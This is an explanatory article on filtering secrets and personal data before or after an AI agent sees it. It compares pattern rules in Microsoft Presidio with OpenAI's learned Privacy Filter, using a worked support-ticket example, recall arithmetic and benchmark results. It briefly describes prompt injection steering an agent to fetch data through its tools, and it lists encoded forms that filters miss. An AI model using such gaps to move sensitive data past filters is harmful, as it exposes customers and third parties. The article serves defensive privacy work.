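# Rule-based and learned filters for the sensitive data an AI agent sees

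## What an agent sees and how it can be filtered

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by reading data and calling tools such as search, email or a database. It may open a customer's account to answer a complaint, or read somebody's calendar to book a trip. The text it reads often contains secrets, which are passwords, API keys and other credentials that give access to whoever holds them. It also contains personal data (PII), which is information that identifies a person or that someone could link to one. Some of this is third-party data, which is about people other than the agent's user. For example, when a user gives an agent access to an inbox, the third parties include everyone who has written to it.

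Two kinds of filter can keep sensitive data from reaching an agent or stop the agent from passing it on. A rule-based filter applies a criterion written in advance, such as a pattern for card numbers, a list of permitted database fields, a confidentiality label, or an access limit. A learned filter learns its criterion from examples, so it can detect things that nobody has managed to write a pattern for, such as unfamiliar names. Many tools combine the two. How much either kind catches, and how much anyone can guarantee about it, depends mainly on where the text comes from and where the filter sits.

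### How text reaches the context

An agent's context is all the text the model can read at a given step. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (words and word fragments) that go into the model when it generates output. At that step, the model can use only its context and what it learned in training, and no filter on the agent's inputs can remove what it learned in training.

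The user's message is the plainest way in. Suppose a software company has an agent that handles support tickets, and this one arrives:

> Hi, Margaret Okafor here. You charged my card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice after I put the new key acme_live_7Qm2xR9dLw4T into our billing script. When you write back, just put Maggs, everyone does. Sorry this took me a week to report. My brother has started dialysis and I've been at the hospital most days.

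The company has received, in five sentences, a card number, an API key, a customer's name, her nickname and a remark about the illness of her brother, who has no dealings with the company.

More text enters the context as the agent works. It searches old tickets for similar complaints and retrieves documents that contain other customers' details. When it calls the billing tool, the tool may return the whole customer record, including the home address, because that was easiest for the programmer who built it. The agent may also load its memory, which is notes it saved outside the context during earlier work.

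Anthropic describes an agent as a model using tools in a loop, so all this can happen many times within one task. Developers increasingly give an agent file paths, links and stored queries instead of the data itself, and let it load what it needs. This keeps out much irrelevant material, but it also means that nobody can list in advance what the context will hold. On long jobs the model may summarise its message history and continue from the summary. The brother's dialysis may then become "delay due to family medical issue", which is harder to find and may last longer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that as an agent's memory accumulates, the data becomes less closely connected to the purpose it was collected for.

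### Three places for a filter

A filter can be applied at the data source. For example, a billing tool might have no permission to read the card column, or a search index might leave out every document with a certain label.

A filter can also inspect text in transit and either remove sensitive passages (redaction) or replace them with a placeholder or stand-in value (masking, which is often reversible). *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes such control points, called interceptors, for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant standard for connecting agents to tools. It matters a lot whether a filter in transit acts on text entering the model or text leaving it.

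The remaining place to filter is where a rule or a model decides which data a task requires, and the agent gets only that. *Minim* (2026) trims what an agent observes before the text goes to a remote model. The earlier AirGapAgent design restricts the agent to the data its task requires, partly as a defence against context hijacking, where an outsider misrepresents the situation to get more data. For memory, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends tagging entries by sensitivity and retrieving only what the current task needs.

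Filtering early protects sensitive data because an agent cannot leak what never enters its context, even if it fully obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or email (prompt injection). This holds only if the agent also lacks tools that could retrieve the data. If it has a tool that can look up a card number, for example, an attacker can use planted text to make the agent fetch it. A reader can also sometimes infer a missing fact from what remains, a long-standing problem with medical records.

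Filtering an agent's outputs is much harder, because the filter must recognise the data in whatever form it leaves. The model can translate a remark, spell out a number in words or put a key in a web address. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work on five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the leaks it classified, 82 percent were rephrasings, such as writing that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" where the record had a diagnostic code. On 1,000 test passages, a search for planted markers and structured identifiers caught 18 percent of the leaks, while a language model acting as judge caught 93 percent. Data can also leave through many channels. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) lists retrieved evidence, the arguments of tool calls and the echoes that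 tools return, as well as the final answer.

A company cannot withhold everything, because an agent cannot refund a duplicate payment without knowing which payment went through twice. El Yagoubi and colleagues masked every field that a scenario did not require in the messages and memory that agents share. Leaks there fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, but task completion also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. That trade-off looks worthwhile for medical records but perhaps not for restaurant bookings.

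### Rule-based and deterministic are different things

Like a rule-based filter, a neural classifier with fixed weights gives the same output every time for the same input, at least on the same software and hardware. The common practice of calling rule-based filters "deterministic" and learned filters "probabilistic" is therefore confusing.

People can work out which inputs a rule will catch without running it. For example, a rule might be "mask any run of 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces, that passes the checksum for card numbers". Anyone can check by hand whether this rule will mask a given string, even one that has never come up before. The only general way to find out whether a classifier flags "Maggs" in a sentence is to run it on that sentence, and the result may differ in another sentence. Its behaviour on new inputs therefore has to be measured.

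A rule can predictably miss sensitive data, and Margaret's ticket shows the limits of written criteria.

A rule can easily catch the card number by its length and checksum. It would miss digits written as words, but that failure is predictable. The API key is nearly as easy to catch if the issuer starts every key with a recognisable prefix such as "acme_live_". An ordinary password has no such format, so a rule could catch it only from the surrounding text, for instance by masking whatever follows "password:".

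Her name has no format either, but the company has it in a customer record, so a written rule can mask whatever matches the name on the account. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* (Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that did much the same with reports to a child protection agency in South Australia. The program took people's names from the structured part of each report, generated variants ("Doe, John", "J. Doe") and replaced matches in the free text with the person's role, such as father. On 100 test reports, it caught 92 percent of name mentions, compared with practically all of the phone numbers and dates.

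This kind of filter misses the nickname unless the company stores it. Nicknames went undetected in 11 of the 100 child protection reports, and names of people missing from the structured fields went undetected in 32. *Clinical records anonymisation and text extraction (CRATE)*, which describes software for medical records, distinguishes known identifiers from unknown ones such as aliases and the names of relatives. A program that works from the records has nothing to match the unknown ones against.

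No written rule about wording can adequately filter out the brother's illness. A list of medical terms catches "dialysis", but it also catches every ticket from a dialysis clinic that uses the software, and it misses "he's on the machine three days a week now". Lukmanjaya and colleagues did not try to mask unusual life events and relied on limiting who could read the reports. A blunter rule would withhold the ticket's entire free-text field from the agent, which would hide all five items but leave the agent nothing to answer.

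### Which data a task needs

The remark about the brother is difficult to handle partly because it is sensitive only in some contexts. Margaret chose to tell the support team, to explain a delay. If the agent saves the remark to memory and a sales agent brings it up in March, that is a mistake, even if the wording is unchanged.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, fits such cases. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that privacy requires information to flow in ways that suit its context and follow that context's norms of distribution. The version that Kochar and colleagues use describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes (in confidence, for example). A pattern for card numbers identifies only the type of information.

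European law sets a narrower test, based on whether the purpose requires the data. The data minimization principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. UK law has the same wording, and the UK regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum they need for their purpose and hold no more. In the 2025 talk *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, Chaudhuri applied the idea to agents, saying that an agent should use a person's Social Security number to file their taxes but not their reimbursements. For Margaret's ticket, the agent needs the complaint, the account and probably the last four digits of the card. It also needs to know that she pasted a key into a ticket and should replace it, but it doesn't need the key itself.

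Somebody or something has to make that judgement for every task, and a request in ordinary language doesn't come with a list of fields. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned it into an optimisation problem. Each sensitive passage in a prompt can stay, give way to something vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or go. The best version is the one that reveals least while the answer stays good enough:

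$$\max_{a}\ \mathrm{Priv}(\tau(x;a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Util}(R(F(\tau(x;a)))) \geq \gamma$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $a$ the list of choices, $\tau(x;a)$ the resulting prompt, $F$ the model, $R$ the step that puts the original values back into the answer, and $\gamma$ the lowest acceptable quality.

The researchers started from the most heavily redacted version of each prompt and gradually restored information until a judge model rated the answer no worse than the original answer. On real chat prompts, GPT-5 reached this point with 85.7 percent of the sensitive passages removed and only 5.7 percent intact, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 69.7 percent intact. People therefore give capable models far more sensitive information than the task requires.

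However, the search compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the model has already read everything. The search therefore measures what a perfect filter could achieve. When Zhou and colleagues had models predict in advance what to remove, the models did badly and tended to share too much.

### Counting what a filter misses

Recall is the share of sensitive items that a filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive. Suppose 20 tickets like Margaret's hold 100 sensitive items, and a filter flags 95 passages, of which 90 are sensitive and 5 are harmless (such as a product named Jordan). Its recall is 90/100, or 90 percent, and its precision is 90/95, or about 95 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is about 92 percent here.

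F1 is convenient for ranking filters but rather bad for deciding whether to trust one with secrets, because it weights a leaked API key the same as a needlessly masked product name. Averages also hide gaps in coverage, meaning the range of data types, languages and written forms that a filter catches in practice. If all ten misses in the example are nicknames, the filter catches only half of the nicknames but all of the other sensitive data.

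Then there is volume. If a filter catches each item with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ items gets through is $1 - r^n$. For 98 percent recall and 50 items:

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Both numbers are realistic. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* puts the recall of the best de-identification algorithms at around 97 to 99 percent. The business documents annotated in *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) averaged 23.9 identifiers a page, counting dates and organisation names, so two pages contain nearly 50. Ten tickets like Margaret's contain exactly 50. Raising recall to 99 percent still leaves about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one of 50 identifiers, and getting that chance under 1 percent takes recall of about 99.98 percent.

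Real errors are not independent. They cluster in certain documents, so for a given average recall, fewer documents leak than if errors were independent, but the leaks are worse. Suppose a filter catches every sensitive item in nine out of ten documents but only 80 percent in the tenth, which is full of typos. With 50 items in each document, average recall is still 98 percent and the average loss is still one item per document, but only about 10 percent of documents leak anything, and each of those leaks around ten items.

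Clustering of errors only slightly reduced the share of documents with exposed values in the one test where the effect is easy to calculate. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) ran several detectors on 1,000 synthetic UK documents with about 26 sensitive values each. GLiNER Guard, an openly available model, caught 95.4 percent of structured identifiers and 88.9 percent of names, addresses and organisations. If its errors were independent, about 88 percent of documents with an average mix of values would keep at least one that was not fully masked. The measured figure was 83.5 percent. The errors did cluster in messy text. Whole values stayed readable in 38.3 percent of the clean documents and in 86.0 percent of those with typos, stray spaces and numbers in unusual formats.

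A filter can also miss some groups' data more often than others'. In one dataset in *Behind the Mask* (2022), Google's name detector missed 51.2 percent of the names of Asian and Pacific Islander people and 18.6 percent of the names of white people. The figures are old, but a detector with good average recall can still handle some customers' names badly. An attacker is the worst case, because someone who finds one written form that gets past the filter can use it every time.

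Rules have the most strongly correlated errors of any filter. The card rule misses every card number written in words and catches every one in the standard digit format, so someone can guarantee what it will catch.

### What a guarantee rests on

A guarantee is a statement about a filter that holds for every input meeting stated conditions. For example, a filter might guarantee that no card number in the standard digit format reaches the model through the ticket tool. This guarantee depends on three conditions, each of which can fail separately.

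The filter, or whoever labels the data, has to identify sensitive data correctly. Lukmanjaya and colleagues matched hospital names against an official list, but the rule caught only 62 percent of mentions because the people writing the reports used abbreviations (such as "EGH" for "Example General Hospital") and misspellings. A label check also misses a confidential document that nobody labelled. Learned filters have difficulty here because nobody can specify in advance which inputs they will identify correctly, even if a company can guarantee that every message passes through the classifier.

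The rule also has to cover the path the data takes. In a set of AgentLeak scenarios without an attacker, a sanitizer on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48 percent to 1 percent. Leaks through messages between agents and through shared memory stayed at 31 percent because that text never passed through the sanitizer. At the software company, a rule on the text of incoming tickets doesn't catch a card number in a screenshot or in the billing tool's reply.

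The filter's code also has to work as intended. Beskorovainyi had to correct a leak check in a benchmark for finding leaks, because the check did not allow for dots between digits and so missed unmasked numbers in that format. Buyers of commercial products often cannot inspect the code. Kochar and colleagues audited the privacy controls of 30 AI products but could record only what the companies document, which may not match what the controls do. The documentation omitted the default for 60 percent of the settings and actions they found.

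## Pattern matching in Microsoft Presidio

Presidio is a Microsoft toolkit that finds personal data in text and replaces it. Its code is open source, so anyone can see exactly which parts are rules and what those rules will catch.

Presidio combines regular expressions with a trained model, but papers often call it rule-based. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) call it "the rule-based detector" in their abstract but describe both components in their methods section. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) lists it as a "rule-based extractor" but uses it to find people's names, which Presidio does with the trained model. Readers may therefore blame the rules when the model misses a name.

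*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) correctly says that Presidio uses regular expressions for highly structured items such as email addresses, phone numbers and US Social Security numbers, and named-entity recognition (NER) for names, places, and national, religious or political groups. In NER, a trained model labels names and similar items in text. The model comes from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the detection method for each type of data, but its entry for people's names is "Custom logic and context", which may be one source of the confusion. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer package*, Presidio can now also use a large language model as an optional detector.

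### From a pattern to a score

Presidio first runs the text through spaCy, which splits it into words, finds their dictionary forms and labels the names. Recognisers then search for particular types of data and give each match a type, a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* shows that Presidio then raises some scores based on nearby words, removes duplicates, and drops matches that score below a threshold or are on the user's list of allowed terms.

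Most recognisers use regular expressions, which are formulas for the shape of a string. Microsoft's *Example 6* builds a recogniser for US ZIP codes from this one:

`\b\d{5}(?:\-\d{4})?\b`

Here `\d{5}` means five digits in a row. The part ending in a question mark allows a hyphen and four more digits, and the `\b` at each end stops the pattern from matching five digits inside a longer number. The pattern matches 90210 but also the 10500 in "we sold 10500 units", so the example gives it a score of just 0.01.

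Context words can raise that score. If the word "zip" appears near the match, Presidio adds 0.35, then raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower. The context can also come from outside the text. If an agent's billing tool returns a database column headed "zip", for example, the developer can pass the column name along with the value. By default, each context term has to be a single word, so "sort code", the British term for a bank branch's number, would not work.

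Presidio then discards matches that score below a threshold. At the default of 0, this recogniser flags every five-digit number. At 0.3, it flags only numbers near the word "zip". At 0.5, it flags nothing, because even numbers near "zip" score only 0.4. Someone who raises the threshold to get rid of false alarms can therefore disable a recogniser without noticing.

Stantchev (2026) points out in *Hardening x402* that Presidio's scores are heuristic weights and not probabilities, so a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40 percent chance that the match is real. Whoever writes a pattern chooses its score. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, describes a similar tool that gives a person's name a score of 0.88 whenever spaCy supplies no probability. A company therefore can't predict how moving the threshold will change the share of errors, and has to measure the effect on its own text.

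### The Luhn check

Some numbers contain a built-in test for typing errors, and Presidio uses it to throw out false matches. Payment cards use the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, one doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The sum of all the digits, doubled and undoubled, must then be divisible by 10. (PCI SSC's *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012), from the card industry's standards body, says to subtract 9 from results "greater than 10", but a doubled 5 has to become 1 as well.)

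Margaret's ticket contained the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111. The digits to double are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which gives 8 and seven 2s. The other eight digits are all 1s and stay as they are:

$$(8 + 7 \times 2) + 8 \times 1 = 30$$

The number passes. If she had typed a 2 at the end by mistake, the total would have been 31 and the number would have failed.

Presidio gives a match the maximum score if the number passes the checksum. If the number fails, Presidio sets the score to the minimum and discards the match, so lowering the threshold doesn't bring it back. A mistyped card number therefore goes through to the agent, even though it can reveal the real one. Someone who knows that exactly one digit is wrong has only 16 possibilities for the real number, because each of the 16 positions has exactly one replacement digit that makes the checksum total divisible by 10.

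The same property explains why the check lets some harmless numbers through. For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a random string passes one time in ten. Nightfall's *Why a Credit Card Number Was Not Detected*, a help page from a company that sells detection software, gives the same figure and says other checks are necessary. Jathanna estimates that random nine-digit strings pass the check for US bank routing numbers at a similar rate, roughly 10 percent.

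Suppose a log contains 50 card numbers and 1,000 random 16-digit order numbers. A pattern for 16 digits flags all 1,050, so its precision is under 5 percent. Adding the Luhn check keeps all 50 cards but only about 100 of the order numbers, which raises precision to about a third. Recall stays the same. The check can only remove matches, so it can't catch a card number written in words or split between two messages.

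US Social Security numbers have no checksum, so Presidio relies on the pattern and on context words for those.

### The same data in another form

An agent's tool calls contain many of the unusual written forms that software produces. Stantchev used Presidio to filter payments under x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for web resources. Every payment request sends a web address, a description and a reason to the seller and to an intermediary that settles the payment. Any of these three fields can contain personal data.

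Stantchev generated 2,000 synthetic records and put personal data into some of them in several forms. An email address might appear as "alice.martin%40example.com", because web addresses encode the @ sign that way. A phone number might appear as "+14155550182", without the separators that most phone patterns include. This form was the main reason the regular expressions missed phone numbers. Names appeared as "john-smith" in the middle of a web address, where there is no sentence for spaCy to analyze.

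The best setting combined patterns with spaCy and used a threshold of 0.5. It had a precision of 97.2 percent and an F1 of 89.8 percent, which implies a recall of about 83 percent. A developer can close a gap like "%40" by adding a pattern, but only after someone notices the gap.

### Replacing what Presidio finds

A separate component, the anonymizer, then edits the text. Microsoft lists replacement, deletion and encryption among the anonymizer's built-in operations, and a user with the key can reverse the encryption. In Margaret's ticket, Presidio would replace the card number. It would probably replace "Margaret Okafor" too, but detecting either that name or "Maggs" depends on spaCy.

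The API key would most likely stay, because Microsoft's list of built-in types doesn't include API keys or passwords. The company could add a recogniser for the key's prefix, though a password without a prefix needs other methods, such as measuring how random a string looks. The list has no type for illnesses either, so the mention of the brother's dialysis stays in the text.

### A test on résumés

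*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to remove personal data from a résumé before a language model turns it into a structured profile. The team, at the Indian arm of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, measured how much the trained part of such a filter adds and how much time it takes.

They generated 100 synthetic résumés for warehouse and logistics workers, averaging 523 characters each. Each résumé contained nine pieces of personal data that counted towards the score: the applicant's first name, last name, email address, phone number, street address, ZIP code and date of birth, and the name and phone number of one reference. Each also contained six terms that had to remain, such as skills, the city and the employer. In total, there were 900 values to remove and 600 terms to keep.

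All four designs had a known-entity rule. The system already has the name of the person whose résumé it is processing, so it searches the text for the full name and each part of it. Matching names from a customer record works the same way. The designs also shared patterns for street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth, and replaced each distinct value with a numbered placeholder such as [PERSON_1].

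The regex design added patterns for emails, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and profile links, and used no trained model. The Presidio design used Presidio with a spaCy model to look for six types of data. The hybrid used Presidio only for people's names and the regex patterns for everything else. The fast hybrid replaced Presidio with a direct call to spaCy's NER component and switched off the rest of the spaCy pipeline.

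| Design | Personal data caught | Median time | 95th percentile | Share of a 9,120 ms model call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.49 ms | 0.002% |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 49.96 ms | 0.41% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 30.23 ms | 43.42 ms | 0.33% |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 13.48 ms | 17.10 ms | 0.15% |

Every design kept all 600 of the terms that had to survive. The regex design missed all 100 names of references and nothing else.

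So the 88.9 percent score means the regex design caught eight of nine values, and it depends on the template as much as on the patterns. With a second reference on each résumé, the design would have caught nine of eleven, or 82 percent. Without the known-entity rule, it would also have missed the applicant's first and last names and scored 67 percent. Jathanna's test of a different tool on 1,060 chatbot queries had a similar result. Patterns alone reached an F1 of 65.1 percent, and adding spaCy's NER raised it by 31.5 points.

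The time figures are a good reason to include a trained model. The 9,120 ms is the median model call in a separate workload, and a faster model would make the filter's share larger. Yashwant and colleagues estimate that the fast hybrid would take about 135 ms on a document ten times as long, which is only 1.5 percent of that call. An agent that filters every tool result adds this delay many times, but it also waits for the model many times. Presidio takes about five seconds to start, while regex takes under a millisecond. The other two designs that load spaCy probably started faster than Presidio because they ran after it, when the files were already in memory.

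The trained model can also fail to load. Yashwant and colleagues recommend falling back to the patterns, since leaking some names is better than leaking everything. Stantchev's filter instead blocks the payment if anything goes wrong. Blocking seems better where the text is full of other people's names, because the patterns would miss every name the system doesn't already have.

### Why the 100 percent does not carry over

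The perfect scores come from a very easy test. The generator drew the references from a list of five names and put them in the same place on every résumé, under the heading "REFERENCES". The known-entity rule already covered the applicants' names, so all NER added to the score was finding those five names repeatedly. Zero misses on 100 references drawn independently from real résumés would suggest a true miss rate below about 3 percent, but five names in one layout can't support that kind of estimate.

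The designs also included fixes specific to this text. SpaCy had labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so the researchers added a stop-list that discards any detected name containing a listed word. This corrected the error, but it might also let through the name of a reference called Jack. The date-of-birth pattern matches only dates that follow "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it would miss "born 17 April 1991".

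The placeholders may also make the model's output worse. "Andre Kowalczyk" became [PERSON_1], but "Andre" alone became [PERSON_2], which could lead the model to treat them as two people. Yashwant and colleagues left the effect of placeholders on the model's output for later work. They describe their corpus as synthetic, short and uniform, and expect all four designs to miss some data in messy real text.

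*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested Presidio on medical and legal documents, where it detected email addresses reliably but often missed locations and wrongly flagged many dates. Presidio also ranked last of five detectors on the multilingual benchmark that Vats and colleagues built.

### What the rules can guarantee

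The home page of Microsoft's *Presidio* warns that "there is no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information". That is true of the toolkit as a whole, but some of its rules support narrow guarantees. A string that matches the card pattern and passes the Luhn check gets the maximum score, so no threshold can remove it. Presidio skips it only if someone has put it on the list of allowed terms or left card numbers out of the search.

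A pattern that depends on context gives a weaker guarantee. The example ZIP recogniser is guaranteed to catch a code only if the threshold is low enough or a context word is nearby, and Presidio recognises context words by the dictionary forms that spaCy supplies. The known-entity rule gives a stronger guarantee because it catches every occurrence of the applicant's name as the system spells it.

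Rules of this kind cannot detect data without a fixed form. Yashwant and colleagues point out that a pattern for any two capitalised words, meant to catch unknown names, would also mask job titles, companies and places. It would still miss a one-word nickname such as "Maggs".

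## A trained detector, OpenAI Privacy Filter

Presidio relies on a separate trained model for names and has no built-in type for API keys. OpenAI Privacy Filter detects both with one trained model and no patterns. OpenAI released it in April 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download it, run it on a laptop and retrain it. In the announcement, OpenAI argued that rules for fixed formats can work well in narrow cases but "struggle with context".

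As with any learned filter, nearly all the evidence about how well it works comes from tests. Its published recall figures range from 98 percent down to 10 percent, partly because of real weaknesses and partly because of disagreement about what is private.

### From language model to classifier

de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe how their team at OpenAI built the filter. They started with a small language model of much the same design as gpt-oss, OpenAI's earlier open-weight models. It had learned to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it.

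The team then replaced the model's output layer, which scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, with one that scores 33 labels for each token already in the text. They also let the model use the text on both sides of a token. A classifier, unlike a model generating text, has the whole document from the start, and the word that shows how to label a token often comes after it, as in "Okafor is my married name".

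Each layer uses banded attention to reduce the compute needed for long documents. A token attends only to itself, the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, a window of 257 tokens. The filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million per token, because each layer contains 128 small networks and sends each token through four of them.

Finally, the team trained the converted model on labelled public and synthetic text. A model from the GPT-5 family labelled the public data that had no labels, so the filter's standard for what is private comes partly from that model's output.

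The filter has eight categories: names of people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a passage, continues it, ends it or forms a whole passage alone. One more label, background, marks everything else:

$$8 \times 4 + 1 = 33$$

If each word were one token, the right labels for "Margaret Okafor here" would be begin-person, end-person and background.

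### From scores to passages

Taking the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce impossible sequences. Suppose the classifier gives these (invented) scores:

| Label | Margaret | Okafor |
|---|---|---|
| single-person | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| begin-person | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| end-person | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| background | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The top labels for "Margaret" and "Okafor" are single-person and end-person, but an end label needs an earlier begin label. The filter therefore uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the valid sequence of labels with the highest total score. That sequence is begin-person and end-person, which scores 4.0, compared with 3.5 for two separate names, so the filter masks "Margaret Okafor" as one name.

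In general, the algorithm looks for the valid sequence of labels $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t} s_t(y_t) + \sum_{t} b(y_{t-1}, y_t)$$

where $s_t(y_t)$ is the classifier's score for label $y_t$ at token $t$, and $b$ is an adjustment for moving from one label to the next. (The full version also has terms for the first and last labels.) It doesn't need to try every sequence. As it moves through the text, it keeps only the best sequence so far for each label that the current token could have.

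Developers can change $b$ through six settings, which control how readily the filter makes transitions such as staying in background text, starting a passage or continuing one. According to Software Mansion's *Interface*, the documentation for one implementation of the filter, the decoder adds each setting to the score whenever the matching transition occurs, and all six are zero by default.

Suppose "Maggs" scores 1.0 as background and 0.6 as a single name, so by default the filter leaves it visible. If the company adds 0.5 for starting a passage, the name scores 1.1 and the filter masks it. But the same 0.5 applies to every word in every ticket, so the filter also masks any ordinary word whose score as a name is less than 0.5 below its score as background. The settings apply to kinds of transition, not to categories, so a company can't use them to make the filter stricter about secrets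 alone.

Tonic.ai, which sells a competing product, tried 30 combinations of two of these settings in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026). On four short examples that the filter had handled badly, aggressive settings recovered 14 of the 15 sensitive items but made the filter flag five times as many passages as before, including "our" and "please" as people's names. Four examples picked for their failures can't show how many false positives higher recall usually brings, but they show that the settings can't substitute for a better classifier.

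### What the categories leave out

OpenAI Privacy Filter has categories for four of the five sensitive items in Margaret's ticket. The card number is an account number, the API key is a secret, and "Margaret Okafor" and "Maggs" are names. The fifth item, her brother's dialysis, has no category. de Bourcy and colleagues explain that the training policy prioritizes identifiers and often preserves context not strongly linked to a particular person.

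The categories also depend on a judgement about privacy. A phone number counts if it belongs to a private person, and a web address counts if it identifies one or is meant for a private audience. Sample API keys and other placeholders don't count. Excluding them should reduce false alarms, but PII Eraser's *A Look at OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, from another competitor, warns that missing a real identifier because it resembled a placeholder is worse than masking a placeholder. Margaret's card number is one that programmers commonly use for testing, so a model trained to ignore sample data might not flag it, while Presidio's rule will.

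In an example from OpenAI's announcement, the filter processes an email about a product launch on September 18, 2026, and replaces the date with a placeholder. This is debatable, because the model card defines a private date as a birth date or another date that identifies a private person, and a launch date does not. Without the date, an agent could not schedule work around the launch.

### PII-Masking-300k

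The filter's highest published recall is on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic collection of short texts in six languages. De Bourcy and colleagues matched the dataset's categories to the filter's eight, dropped those with no counterpart, and tested on nearly 48,000 examples. They did not train the filter on the dataset's training portion.

The filter had 98.0 percent recall, 94.0 percent precision and an F1 of 96.0 percent when measured by tokens. Its F1 was 92.6 percent when measured by whole passages. The token F1 is higher because a filter that masks only part of an address still gets credit for the tokens it masks.

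The team calculated these "baseline" scores after cleaning the labels with rules, for example by removing labels from entries such as "Unknown". They then used GPT-5.4 to review passages that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not. It classified about 10,000 of them, in 8,000 examples, as real personal data that the dataset's creators had failed to label. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. Excluding the roughly 10,000 passages raised precision to 96.8 percent and F1 to 97.4 percent, while recall barely changed, at 98.1 percent.

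The correction is reasonable, but it found missing labels only where the filter had flagged something. Personal data that both the labels and the filter missed is still not counted. With so many labels missing, the true recall could be lower than 98 percent. The team also tried to check labelled passages that the filter had missed, but GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers on only 85 percent of those, so the team left those labels unchanged.

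Others got lower scores on the same dataset. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested 2,000 examples, required exact boundaries, and measured 84.9 percent recall and an F1 of 85.5 percent. Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026), in *ASIRF*, accepted partial overlaps while testing a rival system and still measured only 80.0 percent recall. OpenAI's label cleaning and choice of categories probably account for some of the gap.

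### Credentials in code

CredData, published by Samsung, contains files from open-source projects in which reviewers marked the real credentials. The filter has to find those without flagging the many strings that only look like credentials. On a test portion, de Bourcy and colleagues measured a token recall of 96.5 percent and a precision of 74.7 percent. Correcting the labels as before raised precision only to 75.0 percent.

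About a quarter of what the filter flagged was therefore not a credential. The team says the filter may mistakenly mask hashes, sample credentials and other random-looking strings. This is a real problem for a coding agent, because the bug it has to fix may involve one of the masked strings.

F1 was only 61.7 percent when scored by whole passages. The team attributes this to disagreements about where a credential starts and ends. Three exposed characters could help a thief guess a short password but not a long API key. Priyadarshini and Ghanem measured a lower recall here too, at 86.1 percent.

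### SPY and the value of retraining

De Bourcy and colleagues used SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, to show how quickly the filter adapts to fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples).

| Share of SPY training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
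| 50% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

The starting precision is low mostly because SPY and the filter have different policies on what to label. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name counts as a false positive. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number, which lowered the starting recall.

Fine-tuning on SPY therefore teaches the filter to ignore third-party data. This would make the filter worse for an agent that reads customers' messages, even though its F1 rose by more than 40 points. A company that fine-tunes the filter needs labels that match its own policy.

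Priyadarshini and Ghanem write that PII-Masking-300k and SPY both match the filter's training data, but de Bourcy and colleagues call SPY slightly out of distribution.

### How much depends on a clue

The team also had language models write short texts to find out what the filter depends on. In one test, each text contained a piece of personal data with a clue before it ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), a clue after it, or no clue. The test used about 1,200 English examples of each kind.

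| Category | Recall, no clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Web address | 83.5% | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Secret | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
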